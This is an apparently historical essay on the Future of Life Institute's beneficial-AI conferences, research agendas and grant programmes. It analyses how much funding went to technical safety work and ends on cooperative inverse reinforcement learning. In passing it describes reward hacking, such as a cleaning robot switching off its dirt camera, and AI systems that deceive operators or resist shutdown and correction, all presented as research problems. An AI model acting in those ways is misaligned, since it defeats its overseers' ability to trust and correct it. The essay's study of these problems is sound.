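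The section on law and ethics covers liability for self-driving cars, machine ethics, autonomous weapons, privacy and the professional duties of computer scientists. Russell and colleagues pointed out that car makers who halved the roughly 40,000 annual deaths on American roads might receive 20,000 lawsuits rather than thanks. The first of three questions on machine ethics is how a self-driving car should weigh a small chance of injuring somebody against near-certain and expensive damage to property. The other two are about consulting the public and setting national standards. None of the three calls for a program like MedEthEx. The technical use for machine ethics appears later, in the section on validity. There, Russell and colleagues repeat Wallach and Allen's point that if an ethical theory takes too long to compute in an emergency, designers need a faster approximation, which ethicists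 and engineers will probably have to work out together.

On verification, Russell and colleagues noted that software engineers had already produced formal proofs for some conventional programs, including seL4, the core of an operating system. The engineers could do this because they knew exactly how the underlying machine behaves. A robot's designers know much less about the world it will operate in, and a robot that learns may change its behaviour over time. Statistical learning theory offers a weaker guarantee, for example that with 99 per cent confidence a system will make mistakes in fewer than 1 per cent of cases. But most of these guarantees assume that future cases come from the same source as the training cases, and even then they require impractically large samples.

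Validity concerns problems that a proof doesn't cover. A verification theorem has the form "if the environment satisfies assumptions φ, then the behaviour satisfies requirements ψ". For example, engineers might prove that a delivery robot never hits a person as long as the floor is dry. The proof doesn't apply when the floor is wet, because φ is then false. Even on a dry floor, the robot can run over a dog without violating ψ if the engineers forgot to mention dogs in it. Further proofs won't catch that omission, because nobody has a formal definition of "beneficial" to check ψ against.

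The near-term security topic includes exploitable software flaws, such as the Heartbleed bug, and the use of machine learning to detect intrusions and malware. Malware detection is useful, but it uses AI to protect ordinary computers and is not research on the safety of AI systems. On the topic of control, Russell and colleagues asked how an automated car should hand over to its driver, and how to reserve scarce human judgment for the decisions where it is most valuable.

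The long-term part depends on the argument that modest preparation is worthwhile if there is a non-negligible chance that researchers will build systems that surpass people at most cognitive tasks, much as home insurance is worthwhile against an unlikely fire. This argument does not require an exact probability as long as the research is cheap. Russell and colleagues also reminded sceptics that the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed nuclear energy as "moonshine" less than 24 hours before Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. The anecdote is weaker support, because it shows only that an eminent expert can be wrong.

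### What the priorities took from MIRI

Much of the long-term part came from MIRI. MIRI had released its own agenda on 23 December 2014, ten days before the guests arrived in San Juan, with an announcement, MIRI's *Our new technical research agenda overview* (2014). Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Aligning Superintelligence with Human Interests*, proposed six topics:

- Realistic world models. The standard theory of learning treats an agent as separate from the world it observes, but a real AI is part of that world. Its designers also have to connect its goal to its picture of the world. If they define the goal in terms of atoms, such as making diamond, the system may not know what to look for once it describes the world in quantum physics.
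- Decision theory, which asks what it means for an action to be the best one available.
- Logical uncertainty, or how to reason well about a mathematical fact without the time to work it out.
- Vingean reflection, or how a system can reason reliably about another system more intelligent than itself.
- Error tolerance. The system should not deceive its operators or resist correction, even if they made mistakes in its design.
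- Value learning, because nobody can write out everything that people care about.

These problems are more abstract than anything in the near-term part. To explain the trouble with decision theory, Soares and Fallenstein used the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players each decide whether to cooperate or defect. Suppose, with invented payoffs, that both get 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 5 and leaves the other with 0. An agent that treats its opponent's move as fixed will defect, since 5 is more than 3 and 1 is more than 0. But if the opponent is an exact copy of the agent, it will make the same move, so the agent will get 3 by cooperating and only 1 by defecting. Soares and Fallenstein wanted a theory that gets this case right and also copes with an opponent that behaves identically only 98 per cent of the time. They thought the question practical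 because a real AI will deal with people and machines that try to predict its actions.

Russell and colleagues kept all six topics from MIRI's agenda and cited both the agenda and the six papers that MIRI lists in support of it. They put Vingean reflection under verification, error tolerance under control and the other four topics under validity. They also added a good deal, including the whole near-term part and research on secure "containers" for AI systems that might misbehave.

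At MIRI, Soares and Fallenstein looked for problems that were relevant to alignment and that researchers would not otherwise study in the course of "normal" AI research. They also insisted that theory come before application where mistakes could be fatal. Russell and colleagues did not adopt MIRI's rule for choosing topics. They recommended any worthwhile research, including the verification of self-driving cars, which industry already had good reason to fund.

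The rule matters because researchers can relabel existing work to fit an agenda. A specialist in software verification could fit the 2015 priorities by describing the same work differently in a grant proposal, while one who took up Vingean reflection would almost certainly have changed direction. The broad agenda therefore attracted more people, but it is less clear how many of them did anything new. Its breadth also confused some applicants. FLI published the priorities alongside its call for grant proposals, and according to Open Philanthropy's *Future of Life Institute grant* (2015), some applicants could not tell what kinds of research were eligible.

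### *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., June 2016) set out a much narrower list. The paper covers only accidents, defined as unintended and harmful behaviour that results from the poor design of real-world AI systems. Four of its six authors worked at Google Brain or OpenAI, and the other two were at Stanford and Berkeley.

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) illustrates its five problems with a household cleaning robot, according to *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024). Two problems come from a faulty objective. The robot might knock over a vase because its instructions don't mention vases (a side effect), or earn its reward for a clean room by switching off the camera that detects dirt (reward hacking). The third problem, scalable supervision, arises when the objective is right but checking often whether the robot meets it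 is impractical. The owner cannot inspect every floor, so the robot has to learn from occasional inspections. The other two problems concern learning. A robot that tries out new ways to mop should not put the mop into an electrical socket (safe exploration), and one that learned its job in a quiet office should not become dangerous in a factory (distributional shift).

| Topic | Soares and Fallenstein, 2014 | Russell and colleagues, 2015 | Amodei and colleagues, 2016 |
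|---|---|---|---|
| Jobs, law, weapons and privacy | Not a topic | Nine of 17 topics | Not one of the five problems |
| Formal proof | For systems that reason about more intelligent ones | Near-term and long-term verification | Not one of the five |
| Foundations of reasoning and decision | Three of six topics | Part of long-term validity | Not one of the five |
| Faulty objectives | Value learning and error tolerance | Validity | Side effects and reward hacking |
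| Resistance to shutdown or correction | Error tolerance | Long-term control | Not one of the five |
| Limited human attention | Not a topic | Part of near-term control | Scalable supervision |
| Unfamiliar conditions | A reason to want reliable designs | Part of validity | Distributional shift |
| Harm while learning | Not a topic | Not a topic | Safe exploration |
| Attacks by outsiders | Not a topic | Security | Not one of the five |

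Amodei and colleagues' list left out economics, law and most of the mathematics that MIRI had contributed. They kept the problems that a machine learning researcher could study with existing systems, and added safe exploration. Others soon built tests for some of these problems. *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (2021) describes AI Safety Gridworlds, a set of simple simulated environments. In one of them, an agent has to get from one place to another without doing anything irreversible. Nobody could have run a comparable experiment on Vingean reflection in 2016. The paper also describes inverse reward design, in which the system treats its given reward as incomplete and so avoids some side effects.

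The narrow list suggests that the breadth of the 2015 priorities did not crowd out technical work. FLI's programme may have helped to produce the list. Christiano and Jacob Steinhardt, who co-wrote it, had attended the Puerto Rico conference, and Dario Amodei had helped Open Philanthropy to review proposals for FLI's grants. These connections do not prove that the programme had an influence, since Christiano was already writing about AI before the conference, and Google Brain and OpenAI had their own reasons to want systems that do not fail.

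MIRI moved in the same direction. In 2014 it had looked for problems that ordinary AI researchers would leave alone, but in its machine learning agenda, Taylor (2016) explored eight research areas and remarked that many of them already interested the wider machine learning community. According to *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants*, Dan Hendrycks and colleagues defined safety research more broadly in 2022 than Amodei and colleagues had, and included monitoring and the effects of AI on larger systems.

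### Asilomar and its 23 principles

FLI held its second conference at Asilomar in California in January 2017, after a two-day workshop for the researchers it had funded. *Beneficial AI 2017* (Conn, 2017) lists five sessions: opening talks, economics, human-level AI, superintelligence, and law, policy and ethics. Of the eight panels, three were on policy, law and ethics, two on economics, and two on human-level AI and its consequences. Only one was on technical safety research, and its six members included Amodei, Soares and Krakovna.

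The session titles again omit some technical material. FLI described the opening session as a review of progress in AI, economics and law, but Krakovna also spoke there. In *Highlights from Asilomar workshop on Beneficial AI*, Krakovna (2017) summarised the grantees' work on value learning, self-modifying systems and anomaly detection. She described Russell's proposal that an AI learn values from human demonstrations, and Evans's reply that people act inconsistently, so the AI would have to allow for their biases. The economists and lawyers in the audience therefore heard about a dispute in safety research.

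The technical panel and the ethics panel shared no members. Wallach and the cognitive scientist Margaret Boden sat on the ethics panel with Francesca Rossi, a computer scientist who had spoken about value learning at the workshop. Rossi at least worked on both subjects, so the separate panels do not prove that the two groups did separate research.

The participants also agreed on a set of principles for AI. The Future of Life Institute's *A Principled AI Discussion in Asilomar* (2017) describes the process. Before the meeting, FLI's staff compiled opinions from existing reports, condensed them into a list and asked attendees for changes. Small groups then revised the principles, in some cases into several competing versions, and everyone voted. FLI kept the 23 that at least 90 per cent of participants supported.

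Four of the 23 in the Future of Life Institute's *Asilomar AI Principles* (2017) are plainly about technical safety:

- AI systems should be safe and secure, and verifiably so where feasible.
- If a system causes harm, people should be able to find out why.
- Designers should make sure that the goals of highly autonomous systems align with human values.
- Systems that improve or copy themselves need strict safety and control measures.

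Another five principles relate more loosely to technical safety. They call for research funding, for developers to avoid races that lead them to cut corners on safety, for explanations of automated judicial decisions, for human choice about what to delegate, and for plans against catastrophic risks. Technical safety thus accounts for 17 per cent of the principles, or 39 per cent if these five are included. The rest cover subjects such as privacy, shared prosperity, weapons and the conduct of researchers. None of the 23 recommends a particular method or experiment.

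The 90 per cent rule favoured statements that few people would oppose. Gizmodo Australia reported that discussions were often contentious, yet the final wording was mild enough for people with opposite views to sign. One principle is to avoid strong assumptions about the upper limits of future AI. Dan Weld, a computer scientist at the University of Washington, agreed with it but disliked the suggestion that superhuman AI might be close. He considered that a distraction from job losses and from terrorists who might use AI to kill. Yampolskiy took the same principle as a reason to assume that AI will become as capable as possible and to prepare for the worst. Support for the principle is therefore very weak evidence of what either man thought researchers should do.

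Weld feared that attention to superintelligence would draw people away from nearer dangers. Yoshua Bengio, a leading deep learning researcher, saw less of a conflict. He argued that inequality makes people more likely to misuse AI, so sharing its benefits is central to safety. If he is right, some of the economic sessions contributed to safety in a broad sense, although not to technical methods.

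### The 2019 meeting on general intelligence

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) held its third conference in Puerto Rico in January 2019, on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most kinds of intellectual work at least as well as people. According to FLI's *Beneficial AGI 2019*, FLI wanted to look further ahead because so many other groups were now working on making present-day and near-future AI safe and beneficial. The five sessions covered overview talks, "destination" (the kind of future people want), technical safety, strategy and governance, and action items. This was the first time technical safety had its own session in the main conference.

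Excluding the coffee break, that session lasted 165 minutes, of which the first 70 went to a talk and a debate on how researchers might reach AGI and the other 95 to safety. The overview session also included 50 minutes of technical safety talks, and students of technical safety had a 40-minute panel on the last day. Safety therefore took up 185 of the roughly 795 minutes of conference sessions, or 23 per cent. Counting sessions by title gives a similar share, one in five, but doesn't reliably show where in the programme the safety material was.

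The titles of individual talks are more informative, because a speaker has presumably worked on the topic, while people who attend a session on the future of humanity may not have. At the workshop before the conference, seven people spoke in the technical safety session, and several had taken up problems from the earlier agendas. Scott Garrabrant of MIRI discussed embedded agency, the problem of how an agent can reason about a world it is part of, which was in MIRI's 2014 agenda. Ramana Kumar of DeepMind spoke on verification, security and containment, all of which appear in the 2015 priorities. Krakovna, by then also at DeepMind, spoke on measuring side effects, the first of the problems from 2016.

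The organisers also scheduled a half-hour debate on synergies and trade-offs between near-term and long-term safety work. Soares, Evans, Catherine Olsson of Google Brain and Neil Rabinowitz of DeepMind took part. Four years after the first conference, FLI evidently still considered it an open question whether the two kinds of work helped each other or competed.

### Workshops at the main AI conferences

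The Future of Life Institute (FLI) believed that its efforts had also changed the programmes of mainstream conferences. In its annual report for 2015, it credited the Puerto Rico meeting, the open letters and the grants with persuading other groups to take up beneficial AI. Its first example was a new workshop on AI, ethics and society at that year's AAAI conference, which it dated to the spring. The timing makes this claim doubtful, because workshop organisers usually ask for papers months in advance and these organisers had probably begun planning before the Puerto Rico meeting.

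The AAAI workshop also had a misleading title. Soares, Yudkowsky and two colleagues presented a paper there on corrigibility, which was the main early work on systems that accept shutdown, and Tegmark contributed one on friendly AI. Anyone classifying papers by workshop title would put both under ethics. The same problem may apply to a symposium that Mallah helped to organise later in 2015 at NIPS (now NeurIPS), a leading machine learning conference. Its title, "Algorithms Among Us: The Societal Impacts of Machine Learning", suggests research on how algorithms affect society, but FLI described it as an event about keeping AI beneficial.

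By 2019 a general AI conference had a workshop with "safety" in its title. CSER's *AISafety workshop at IJCAI 2019* lists Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh and José Hernández-Orallo among the organisers, and CSER, a Cambridge research centre that studies existential risk, sponsored the workshop. Both men had attended FLI's second conference, and Ó hÉigeartaigh had also attended the first. People from the beneficial AI meetings were helping to create places where AI researchers could publish on safety. This counts as broadening only if the workshop led some of those researchers to start working on a safety problem.

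Annual totals of papers on "responsible AI" or "social impact" have a related weakness. Papers on fair lending, medical privacy and systems that deceive their operators can all count as responsible AI, so the total can grow for years even if the number of papers on deception does not. A conference track devoted to alignment avoids most of this mixing, but its first-year total will include papers by researchers who had worked on the same problems for years and previously submitted to a general machine learning track.

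## The 2015 beneficial AI grants and what they paid for

Soon after the Puerto Rico conference, Elon Musk pledged $10 million to the Future of Life Institute (FLI) for research on keeping AI beneficial. By July 2015, FLI had picked 37 projects from nearly 300 applications. About half of the money went to technical safety work, roughly as FLI had planned. It is harder to establish how much of that work was new, and the best evidence is a 2017 review by Open Philanthropy, which had helped fund the grants.

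### How FLI chose the projects

Musk said he was giving the money because so many leading AI researchers had called AI safety important. CSER (2015) announced that most of it would go to technical research and the rest to fields such as economics, law and ethics. The Future of Life Institute set aside about $6 million for a first round. Its call for proposals, *Grants RFP Overview* (2015), gave a rough forecast that 50 per cent would go to computer science, 20 per cent to policy, 15 per cent to law, ethics and economics, and 15 per cent to education.

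Any project was eligible if it aimed to make AI more robust or beneficial rather than more capable. FLI gave priority to research that would still matter if AI far surpassed its abilities at the time, but it also accepted near-term projects that might be first steps toward long-term solutions. It wanted to fund work that would otherwise go undone, so it told applicants that a good candidate for its money would generally be a poor candidate for a grant from a company, DARPA (the US military's research agency) or the US National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds basic research.

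The applicants asked for $105 million in total, according to the Future of Life Institute's *2015 Annual Report* (2016). About one in eight succeeded, and the winners together received about 6 per cent of that sum.

FLI could spend only $6 million of Musk's money in this round, and had to spread it evenly over three years. A two-year project that cost $200,000, for example, would use $100,000 in each of the first two years and leave $100,000 idle in the third. Open Philanthropy contributed a further $1,186,000, which allowed FLI to fund more projects, including short ones. Open Philanthropy's staff also suggested that some applicants spread their work over a longer period, and many agreed. Dario Amodei, an Open Philanthropy adviser, joined the review panel and argued for 11 proposals in the first round of review. Ten of them advanced, and four of those won grants.

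FLI had advertised project grants of roughly $100,000 to $500,000, but later told finalists they had a better chance if they asked for less than $100,000. Ten of the 32 research projects received less than that. The largest grant, $342,727, went to Stuart Russell's project at Berkeley. Open Philanthropy suspected that the pressure on budgets had led some strong applicants from leading institutions to withdraw, and that this partly explained why deep learning, then the fastest-moving part of AI, was somewhat under-represented.

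The biggest award by far was $1.5 million to Nick Bostrom for a strategic research centre shared by Oxford and Cambridge. FLI wanted a centre to compare possible AI policies, for instance on whether anyone could verify that companies or governments complied, and to forecast how AI would develop under each policy. The remaining four grants paid for conferences, workshops and courses.

### Why the published totals differ

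FLI has published several totals for the programme. The "$11M" in the headline of its July 2015 announcement is the whole fund, Musk's $10 million plus $1,186,000 from Open Philanthropy. FLI planned to keep about $4 million for whichever areas turned out to be most promising, which left about $7.2 million for the first round. This is close to the "about $7M" that Tegmark (2015), in *And the winners are…*, expected to pay over three years, and to the $7.1 million in FLI's annual report.

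The 37 recommended amounts in the same annual report add up to only $6,704,830. The Future of Life Institute's *2015 AI Safety Grant Program*, an archive of the projects, has a still lower total of $6.5 million. FLI has not explained these gaps. It had warned applicants that a committee would review every multi-year grant annually and would probably cut or end some, so it may have paid out less than it first recommended. Its current list of programmes, *Grantmaking work*, has 34 grants for 2015 instead of 37. Three grants may have lapsed, or the archive may be incomplete.

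The recommended amounts are the most useful for working out what the money was for, because FLI published one for each project.

### How much went to technical safety work

Seb Farquhar, who compiled AI Impacts' 2017 count of AI safety funding, sorted 34 of the 37 grants by field and put 21 under technical safety. Seven of those are labelled "value loading", the problem of getting human values into a machine. His figures for 2016 are about a third of each grant, rounded to the nearest $10,000. Technical projects account for $1.25 million of the $1.79 million total, or 70 per cent. Adding the strategy centre's $500,000 for that year lowers the share to 55 per cent.

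Farquhar left out Peter Asaro's grant on legal liability for autonomous systems, Heather Roff's on human control of weapons, and Moshe Vardi's for a summit on AI and the future of work. None is mainly technical, so omitting them makes the programme look more technical than it was. When they are included and FLI's exact amounts replace the rounded ones, technical safety work accounts for 65 per cent of the money if the strategy centre is excluded and 51 per cent if it is included.

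| Farquhar's category | Grants | Recommended amount | Share of all money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical safety | 21 | $3,406,883 | 51% |
| Strategy, without the centre | 7 | $770,248 | 11% |
| Oxford-Cambridge strategy centre | 1 | $1,500,000 | 22% |
| Ethics | 2 | $325,000 | 5% |
| Outreach | 2 | $268,050 | 4% |
| Rationality training | 1 | $111,757 | 2% |
| Left out of the count | 3 | $322,892 | 5% |

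The seven grants labelled value-loading total $1.07 million, 31 per cent of the technical money, but the label is unreliable. One of the seven funded Adrian Weller's study of AI agents that police other AI agents, which is closer to oversight. Russell's grant was for value alignment but isn't among them, and adding it would raise the share to 41 per cent.

Some of the decisions about what is technical could also have gone the other way. Three of the abstracts that FLI published are good test cases:

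- Vincent Conitzer of Duke University wanted to build moral considerations such as promises, privacy and family roles into an AI system. He planned to use surveys and machine learning to find out which of them affect people's judgments. Farquhar put this under ethics. But he counted Daniel Weld's project as technical, and Weld also wanted to give machines ethical constraints, in the form of social norms that a planning system would not knowingly violate.
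- Stefano Ermon of Stanford wanted better software for reasoning about probabilities, such as the chance that a pedestrian will step into the road. Exact methods were too slow for large problems, and most of the faster ones came with no guarantee of accuracy. He proposed a fast method that would certify its own answers. Farquhar counted this as technical safety work, but it is also ordinary AI research that would make many products better.
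- Long Ouyang of Theiss Research studied program synthesis, in which a user describes a goal and the computer writes a program for it. Existing tools take people too literally. Asked for a word that starts with the letter a, one might return just "a". Ouyang wanted the software to work out what the user meant. Farquhar filed this under value loading, though the likeliest harm is a useless program.

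Without the strategy centre, technical safety work gets 59 per cent of the money if none of the three projects count and 69 per cent if all of them do. With the centre included, the range is 46 to 54 per cent. If technical safety work means methods for preventing unintended harm, Conitzer's project should probably be added, Ermon's can stay and Ouyang's should be removed. The share is then 67 per cent without the centre and 52 per cent with it, so adding Conitzer's project nearly offsets removing Ouyang's.

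These three grants can therefore move the result by about ten percentage points, and deciding whether to include the centre moves it by about fifteen. People who quote 70 per cent and people who quote about half may agree on every project.

The final split was also close to FLI's forecast. Technical safety work received 51 per cent of the money, and FLI had expected 50 per cent to go to computer science, a slightly different category. The centre alone received 22 per cent, against an expected 20 per cent for policy. Conferences and teaching received 7 per cent, less than half of what FLI had expected for education. FLI had therefore planned from the start to fund policy and law, and there is no sign that this funding displaced technical projects during the review.

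### Open Philanthropy's evaluation

Open Philanthropy's *April 2017 Update on Grant to the Future of Life Institute* (2017) sorts many of the projects by how promising they looked after about a year and a half. It mostly leaves out their names, because Open Philanthropy's staff did not want rough impressions to damage anyone's reputation. One group consists of people and organisations in effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. Many of its members worry about advanced AI.

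| Group | Grants | Would the work have gone ahead anyway? |
|---|---|---|
| Particularly likely to help the field grow | 4 | No estimate |
| Promising enough for Open Philanthropy to consider funding directly | 9 | Unlikely |
| Policy and strategy | 6 | Somewhat likely, for at least some |
| People and organisations in effective altruism | 8 | Somewhat likely, in a similar form |
| The Center for Applied Rationality and its summer programme | 2 | No estimate |

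These groups add up to 29, so at least eight of the 37 grants are in none of them. Open Philanthropy judged that the work probably depended on the programme for only nine grants, about a quarter of the total. For up to 14 others, it thought it somewhat likely that at least some of the work would have happened anyway. Daniel Dewey, its programme officer for AI risk, had little confidence in the ratings of promise because the organisation had not evaluated the projects in depth.

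Open Philanthropy's staff had taken part in the selection and knew that about eight of the successful proposals had been below the funding cutoff when Open Philanthropy decided to contribute. They read the first-year reports on these projects and concluded that six had gone fairly well and two had made less progress than expected. They were not certain that all eight had needed Open Philanthropy's money, since FLI might have funded some of them anyway by cutting the budgets of other projects.

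The Future of Life Institute (FLI) counted 43 peer-reviewed papers and 87 workshops as the grants' output. Its *2016 Annual Report* (2017) describes the 87 as workshops that grantees "organized and/or participated in", so giving a talk at somebody else's event could count. Forty-three papers is a respectable number for 37 grants at that stage, but research takes time to reach print, and some of the papers may report work that began before the grants. Open Philanthropy used both figures only as a rough guide to how many researchers had encountered ideas about safety.

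A change at the NSF may have mattered more than any single project. The foundation was preparing a call for research on intelligent systems that monitor and assess themselves, and Russell argued for including language similar to FLI's. Open Philanthropy understood that Hector Munoz-Avila, a programme director at the NSF, had contacted Russell partly because of the 2015 open letter, but did not know whether the grants had also played a part. On this account, the beneficial AI programme influenced how a government funder described its research, but the letter could have had that effect without the grants.

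The claims about wider effects are mostly guesswork. Open Philanthropy thought that a DARPA programme on explainable AI might be related to the publicity around the grants, but had no specific information about a connection. Its staff also thought press articles on AI risk had become more accurate and sympathetic, but could not tell how much the grants had contributed. They believed the grants programme had made safety research seem more legitimate and had prompted AI researchers in neighbouring fields to consider working on it. Both effects are plausible, but the staff offered no measurements of them.

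Open Philanthropy was not a neutral judge, because it had helped to fund the programme it was assessing. Dewey had helped FLI to run the competition before he joined its staff, and FLI staff reviewed the text before publication. Among the benefits, Open Philanthropy listed a workshop at a leading machine learning conference by Jacob Steinhardt, one of its technical advisers. It had also disclosed in 2015 that several of its staff had friends or former colleagues among the applicants. These connections would tend to produce a favourable verdict, so Open Philanthropy's criticisms deserve more weight than its praise.

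### Existing research under a new description

The most important criticism came from Open Philanthropy, which wanted grantees to identify or solve open problems in controlling AI and making it reliable. By 2017 it was "somewhat more concerned" that some proposals would do this only in name. This is the most direct evidence of such relabelling in the programme, because it comes from people who had read the proposals and some of the progress reports. But Open Philanthropy described relabelling only as a possibility, and it didn't name any projects or say how many worried it, so the extent of the problem is unclear.

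The Future of Life Institute (FLI) anticipated that researchers might repackage fairly mainstream AI projects for the competition. In its answers to applicants, *An International Request for Proposals*, FLI called this "fishing for money" and warned that it would not fund such proposals, or renew them if it had funded them by mistake. Finalists also had to explain how the project fitted into their current research and list their other sources of money. These rules would catch a crude attempt, but they are less useful against a researcher who sincerely believes that an existing project is relevant to safety.

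André Platzer's grant is a difficult case of this kind. Platzer, at Carnegie Mellon University, had already built KeYmaera, a program that checks proofs about machines that combine computer decisions with physical motion. Researchers had used it, with considerable effort, to analyse a collision avoidance system for aircraft. With $200,000 from FLI, he proposed to reduce that effort for systems that rely on AI. He described the project as a continuation of his earlier work, which was already technical safety research before FLI existed. The grant may have moved that work toward AI, but not all of the project counts as new safety research.

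Thomas Dietterich of Oregon State University described a bigger change. AI researchers had long studied uncertainty about things they knew might happen, and he expected the FLI grant to launch work on "unknown unknowns", the aspects of the world that a system's designers have not anticipated. He planned to develop algorithms that would detect unexpected changes, act cautiously and ask people for help. His remarks were for FLI's press release, where grantees had reason to present their projects as new, but he did name a problem that he thought the field had neglected.

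The small size of the grants probably made new research directions less likely. Open Philanthropy was surprised that many projects ran for three years on an average of about $60,000 a year, less than it would expect a single graduate student to cost. A professor with that budget can more easily add a safety question to an existing project than hire someone to start a new one. But FLI did not require earlier publications on the subject, and told applicants it wanted to encourage people to enter areas they had not had the opportunity to work in before.

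### What changed in later rounds

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) narrowed its second round of grants, the *2018 International AI Safety Grants Competition* (2017), to research on artificial general intelligence (AGI). It said that many other groups were already working on nearer problems, and later gave a similar reason for the focus of its 2019 conference. Applicants had to address AGI directly or show that their project was a necessary step toward making it safe. FLI raised the expected share for computer science and related technical fields from about 50 to about 70 per cent, and kept the warning about fishing for money.

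According to the Future of Life Institute's *2018 Annual Report* (2019), 181 teams applied for a total of $47 million. Ten received a total of $2 million, again from Musk's original $10 million pledge. The two rounds together account for at most about $8 million of that pledge.

Two of the ten projects are clearly not technical. Allan Dafoe, then at Yale, studied the governance of AI, and The Anh Han of Teesside University modelled incentives for competing developers to keep safety agreements. Together they received 25 per cent of the money, so the technical share is at most 75 per cent. José Hernández-Orallo's project on what makes an AI system general and James Miller's guide to utility functions, which economists use to score outcomes, are theoretical and harder to classify. Without them, the technical share falls to 60 per cent. Both figures are above the 51 per cent of 2015, but much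 of the difference is due to the strategy centre.

The narrower call left applicants less room to relabel their work, but they could still continue what they were already doing. The Future of Life Institute's *2018 AGI Safety Grant Program* includes an abstract in which Marcus Hutter of the Australian National University proposed to extend Universal AI, a mathematical theory of general intelligence he had worked on for a decade. He intended to apply it to a different problem, how people can control a machine more intelligent than they are. Peter Stone of the University of Texas wanted human teammates to give robots negative feedback for actions they considered morally bad. His project combines machine ethics with learning from feedback, so it would be as hard to classify as Conitzer's.

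After 2018, FLI funded a wider range of subjects. In 2021 it announced a $25 million programme on existential risk and began to fund doctoral students and postdoctoral researchers in technical AI safety. Unlike the earlier grants, fellowships pay for a person's training, and a student has no long-established research programme to relabel. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Fellowships*, FLI will take no applications in autumn 2026 while it reconsiders the programme.

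FLI's other programmes since 2021 have had little to do with technical safety. One funded ten projects on nuclear war. FLI's *New $4 million grants program!* announced money for work against the concentration of power through AI. FLI's institutional grants for 2024 included general support for Encode, a youth organisation that campaigns on AI policy, though FLI also took part in a funding round on safety guarantees built into computer hardware. In the same year, it awarded $240,000 to 16 projects on how AI could safely help with problems such as poverty, disease and climate change (Future of Life Institute, 2024). These last projects were close to AI for good, but the grants averaged $15,000 each and were a very small part of this beneficial AI funder's work.

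FLI's technical fellowships ran alongside its newer programmes for several years, so FLI was adding subjects at least as much as replacing them. The newer programmes look like a move away from technical research, but they displaced it only if their money would otherwise have gone there, which the programme titles don't show.

### Whether the recipients stayed in safety research

Several recipients of the 2015 grants were still working on safety years later. Conn (2018) reported in *$2 Million Donated to Keep Artificial General Intelligence Beneficial and Robust* that Owain Evans and Ermon both won grants again in 2018. Ramana Kumar, who had a 2015 grant at Cambridge to study self-modifying agents, was at DeepMind by 2019 and still speaking about safety. Paul Christiano and Steinhardt helped write *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. Michael Wellman of the University of Michigan, whose first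 grant was to study AI threats to the financial system, later received money from Open Philanthropy as part of a $15.7 million programme on alignment and deep learning.

This list is biased toward people who stayed in the field. Someone who finished a project in 2018 and went back to other work doesn't appear in later grant announcements or on conference programmes. Some of those who stayed were already interested before the money arrived. Evans, Christiano and Steinhardt had all attended the Puerto Rico conference before FLI called for proposals. Evans's second project tested one of Christiano's ideas for supervising very capable AI systems.

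Ermon's record is better evidence that the programme changed someone's research, because his subject changed. In 2015 he proposed making probability calculations more reliable, and in 2018 he proposed having AI systems learn from human demonstrations how to behave among other agents, which he presented as a contribution to value alignment. FLI paid for both projects, so he may have been following its priorities. Wellman's later grant came from a separate competition with stricter limits on subject, so it is less likely that he was only adapting to one funder's wishes, although Open Philanthropy had also contributed to the 2015 round.

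## Technical methods traced back to the programmes

Several people who received 2015 grants from the Future of Life Institute (FLI) stayed in safety research, but that does not show that the grants produced methods still in use. Three of the grants are worth checking because developers still work on their subjects: how an AI system can learn what people value (Stuart Russell), how people can oversee a system without inspecting everything it does (Paul Christiano), and how a machine can make moral judgments (Vincent Conitzer). Only Russell's grant has a well-documented technical legacy, which is mostly theory. The method closest to Christiano's proposal became a standard part of training chatbots, but FLI's money probably had little to do with it.

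### Three tests for a line of descent

The evidence that a later method descends from a grant is strong if the method passes three tests: its inventors credit the grant in their paper (the funding test), some of them held the grant (the people test), and nobody had already published the idea (the novelty test).

Each test can mislead. Researchers often thank everyone who paid any part of their salaries, so an acknowledgement doesn't prove that the money was necessary. A small grant may give a student time to develop an idea that appears years later in work for another employer, who gets the credit. Even a new idea might have occurred to somebody else a year later. A method that passes all three tests has a credible link to the grant, but might have appeared without it.

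| Grant | Later method | Funding test | People test | Novelty test | Position in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russell, value alignment | Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning and the off-switch game | Passes | Passes | Mostly passes | Active theory, little direct use in chatbots |
| Christiano, human oversight | Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences | Fails | Passes | Fails, except for scale | Standard in training chatbots |
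| Conitzer, moral judgment | Delphi and the laboratories' value documents | Fails | Fails | Fails | The documents are in use, but have other origins |

### Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, a programmer supplies a reward function (a rule that scores outcomes), and the system learns by trial and error to raise its score. Inverse reinforcement learning starts with someone's behaviour and looks for a reward function that would explain it. Russell described this method in 1998. In 2015, according to the abstract that the Future of Life Institute published, the core of the value alignment project was to be "a cooperative, game-theoretic extension" of this method.

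Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, including Russell, carried out that plan in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016). They saw two faults in the older method. A robot that watches someone make coffee and adopts that person's reward function will try to get coffee for itself, when it should get coffee for the person. People who make coffee efficiently are also poor teachers, because they don't stop to show where the spare filters are.

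Their alternative is a game between a human and a robot, with these parts:

- S, the set of possible states of the world.
- A_H and A_R, the actions open to the human and to the robot.
- T, the probability of each next state, given the present state and both players' actions.
- Θ, the set of things the human might want. The true one, θ, stays fixed, and only the human knows it.
- R, the reward, which depends on the state, both actions and θ. Both players receive the same reward.
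- P₀, the starting probabilities for the state and for θ, which both players know.
- γ, a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much later rewards count.

At each step, the human and the robot both see the state, act, and see each other's action. Because the robot's reward depends on a parameter θ that it cannot see, the robot gains by learning about θ and the human gains by teaching it, so nobody has to program either behaviour separately.

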